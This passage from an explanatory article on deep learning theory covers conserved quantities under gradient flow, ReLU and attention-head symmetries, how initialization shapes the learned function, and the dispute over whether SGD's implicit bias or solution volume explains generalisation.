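| Steps of size 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) |
| Same speed for both weights | (2.41, 0.41) |
| Gradient flow with weight decay 0.01 | (0.995, 0.995) |

The fourth rule is a simplified version of Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. If both weights always move at the same speed, a − b stays constant instead of a² − b². Which quantity is conserved therefore depends on the training rule as well as the network design.

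Noise can keep the imbalance shrinking after the network has learned the task. Suppose the correct output varies randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error then never stays at 0, and with steps of size 0.1 the imbalance shrinks by about 0.3% per step. But the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, disappears if the network fits every example exactly. Adding independent noise of equal size to a and b doesn't by itself favour balance, because on average it raises a² and b² equally. According to *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018), the noise in SGD has a correlation structure that systematically favours wide minima.

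### The scale of ReLU neurons

Every hidden ReLU neuron has the same rescaling symmetry. Wherever the derivatives exist, gradient flow therefore preserves

(sum of squared incoming weights) + bias² − (sum of squared outgoing weights)

for each neuron. In the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, this gives 128 conserved quantities, one for each rescaling. If its weights are generic, the function and these quantities together determine the scale of every neuron. Only the order of the neurons remains open.

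An interpreter may not need the exact starting weights. Kaiming initialization, a common rule, sets the biases to 0 and draws each weight with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron it feeds. In the digit classifier, the squared incoming weights of a hidden neuron add up to about 2 and its squared outgoing weights to about 0.16. The difference between these sums is usually between 1.6 and 2.1, and it stays constant under gradient flow, so the initialization rule alone nearly fixes each neuron's scale. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) examines the distribution of such quantities under Xavier initialization, another common rule.

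### Symmetries with and without conserved quantities

Not every continuous symmetry has a conserved quantity. Gegenfurtner and colleagues find that, for two of the hidden symmetries of ReLU networks described earlier, mixing always-on neurons has conserved quantities but sliding a hidden boundary has none.

For each pair of always-on neurons in a layer, gradient flow preserves the dot product of their outgoing weights minus the dot product of their incoming weights and biases. Pairing a neuron with itself gives its rescaling quantity again, so two always-on neurons have three conserved quantities. These quantities are conserved only while the weights keep the signs that make the neurons always on.

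The hidden boundary behaves differently. In the network [[x + t]₊ − [y]₊ − 1 − t]₊, the value of t has no effect on the function. Let p be the bias of the first neuron, w its weight into the second layer and q the bias there. Wherever the output is positive, it depends on p, w and q only through w(x + p) + q, so gradient flow always changes p at w times the rate it changes q.

Suppose q rises by 1 while w is 1. Then w increases to 2, q falls by 1, and w returns to 1. Now q and w are back where they started, but p has risen by 1 and then fallen by 2. The final value of p depends on the order of the changes, which depends on the data, so no quantity built from p, q and w alone can stay constant on every such path. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove the result by showing that the partial derivatives of any quantity conserved under this symmetry would contradict each other.

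Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, generalize this in a theorem for smooth networks. Every conserved quantity comes, at least locally, from a symmetry of the loss. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) had left open whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. However, some symmetries have no corresponding conserved quantity. In a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, Nguyen and Montúfar find four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, with none corresponding to rotations of the hidden representation.

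Conserved quantities may therefore not determine which solution training reaches, but they can determine some of its properties. For example, when a two-layer linear network learns to multiply its input by a constant, these quantities determine the singular values of its weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions.

Attention heads lie in between. In a head with queries and keys of length d, the query and key matrices together have d² free directions and d(d + 1)/2 conserved quantities, and so do the value and output matrices. Ignoring biases, GPT-2 Small has 1,179,648 of these free directions and 599,040 conserved quantities, about half as many. The theorem assumes gradient flow, so Nguyen and Montúfar also trained a language model by SGD with a constant step size. The quantities could stay approximately constant while the model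 learned, but for some groups of weights they drifted during long runs.

### The start can also change the function

In the examples so far, different starting weights led to the same function. But many functions usually fit the training data, and the starting weights can affect which one the network learns.

A network with two inputs computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Its only training example has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 and correct output 1. If we start with b₁ = b₂ = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = α, the network outputs 0 for every input, whatever α is, so all these starting points lie in the same exact fiber.

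Under gradient flow, each slope aᵢbᵢ ends at (α²/2)·sinh(2xᵢτ), where τ is whatever value makes the network fit the example. The network learns approximately 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ if α = 10, and approximately 0.998x₁ + 0.005x₂ if α = 0.01. For the new input (0, 1), the first network outputs about 0.4 and the second about 0.005. When the starting weights are large, the slopes grow in proportion to the inputs, but when they are small, each slope grows faster as it gets larger, so the slope with the larger input ends up much larger than the other.

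Two networks that behave identically before training can thus behave differently after it, even when trained on the same data with the same rule. Training a large network involves many more such choices, and researchers disagree about what determines them.

### Optimizer or volume?

The usual explanation for why networks generalise is the optimizer's implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this as a tendency of gradient-based training to find solutions that work on new data, even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay. The volume hypothesis is instead that such solutions fill most of the region that fits the training data, so almost any method of fitting the data would find one.

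Early evidence for volume came in 2018, when *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reported that two variants of SGD found each function with roughly the same probability as sampling at random from the weights that fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made a larger comparison. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They recorded each network's answers on 100 test images and counted networks with identical answers as one function.

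There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists of answers. The team drew a million samples from SGD and a million from an approximation to random sampling. 913 lists appeared in both sets, and they accounted for 97.70% of the SGD samples and 99.96% of the random ones. A few tens of lists made up 90% of the samples in each set. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling, so SGD had no advantage. The team stopped most runs as soon as the network fit the training data, but Adagrad, a variant of SGD, still had an average error of 1.53% after 64 further passes through the data.

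This is strong evidence that volume matters in that experiment, but it has two limits. The researchers calculated the random samples with a Gaussian process, which describes networks of infinite width. Agreement on 100 images also doesn't show whether SGD and random sampling would produce the same functions on a finer test.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation by guessing weights. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeated this until a network classified all the training examples correctly. With few training examples, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained by SGD. Fitting the training examples does not guarantee this accuracy, since their slides, *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), show networks deliberately trained with SGD to fit 11 examples and fail on five others.

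Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison between SGD and guessing, which is that the result depends on how SGD's starting weights are chosen. They repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image classifiers, each fitted to 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With Kaiming initialization, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guessing hardly changed.

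Multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number doesn't change which class these ReLU networks choose, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing. It does affect SGD. Large weights produce extreme scores, so as soon as the network gets the training images right, its loss is close to 0, the gradients are tiny and learning nearly stops. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared guessing with SGD that had stopped early.

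Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fit the training images, and it almost always improved their test accuracy. In this setting, the networks that generalise best therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and SGD moves towards that part.

Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute that gain to the optimizer. Deeper networks generalised worse under guessing, and no better and often worse under SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

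The conflict with the results from Mingard's team may come from the amount of data. Many different functions fit 16 examples, so the optimizer can have a large effect on which one training finds, but with 10,000 examples there may be little variation left for it to affect. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) compares networks trained on small and large data sets. A network trained on the larger set also fits the smaller one, but training on the smaller set alone doesn't find such a solution. The paper proposes that these solutions occupy too little volume. Peleg and Hein had seen something similar when a narrow network trained on 400 images generalised much better than those SGD found with fewer images. So SGD's bias towards good solutions has limits, and it may fail when their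 volume is too small. The relevant volume is the total over all solutions of a kind, since many small regions can together have more volume than one large region.

Scherlis and Belrose think the simplest version of the volume hypothesis, in which training amounts to random sampling among the fits, is probably false for real networks. But they also found that overfitted networks occupy smaller neighbourhoods, which is consistent with a weaker version in which volume influences the outcome without deciding it. *Deep lifts* (2026) takes the other side of the dispute and argues, in the words of its title, that networks "can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer".

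The evidence so far suggests that volume can explain why a network rarely ends up with one of the worst fits, but the results with different starting weights show that the training procedure can have a large effect of its own.

### What an interpreter can use

Knowing how a network was trained most clearly narrows the possible scales of its weights. If training used small steps and no weight decay, the initialization rule predicts the difference in size between each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. If training used plain gradient steps with weight decay on all weights and biases for long enough, the two should be nearly equal in size. An interpreter who has the weights can check either prediction. Comparing the sizes of activations then becomes meaningful between networks that were trained the same way, although these sizes still give no information about the function.

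Weight decay can determine more than the scale of the weights. In the two-layer linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, the function alone barely constrains the similarities between hidden representations, but the function and long enough training with weight decay together determine them. The hidden layer can still be rotated without changing the function or these similarities, so the role of a single neuron remains undetermined.

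The random seed still determines the order of the neurons, and often the function too, as the disagreements between retrained ResNet-50 copies showed. Even in Mingard's experiment, where SGD was most predictable, a few tens of answer lists accounted for 90% of the probability. We may learn from the recipe what most networks trained that way do, but the one under study may be an exception.

If we knew the seed and the exact order of the computations, we could remove this uncertainty by repeating the training to get the same weights. But several explanations can still fit those weights.

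Applying a tendency found in small networks to large ones is risky. Guessing is feasible only with very little data. If each guess has an even chance of getting each yes/no example right, fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 100 takes about 10³⁰. Peleg and Hein therefore couldn't check whether their result about depth holds with more data, and they point out that deeper networks often generalise well when data are plentiful.

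Large language models are also trained under different conditions. They usually never fit all their data, so their errors don't vanish and the noise in SGD persists. Small departures from conservation can then accumulate over a long run. Developers also commonly use Adam and weight decay, under which the conserved quantities of gradient flow are at best approximately conserved. To rely on such a quantity in a large model, an interpreter would have to measure it in weights saved at several points during training.
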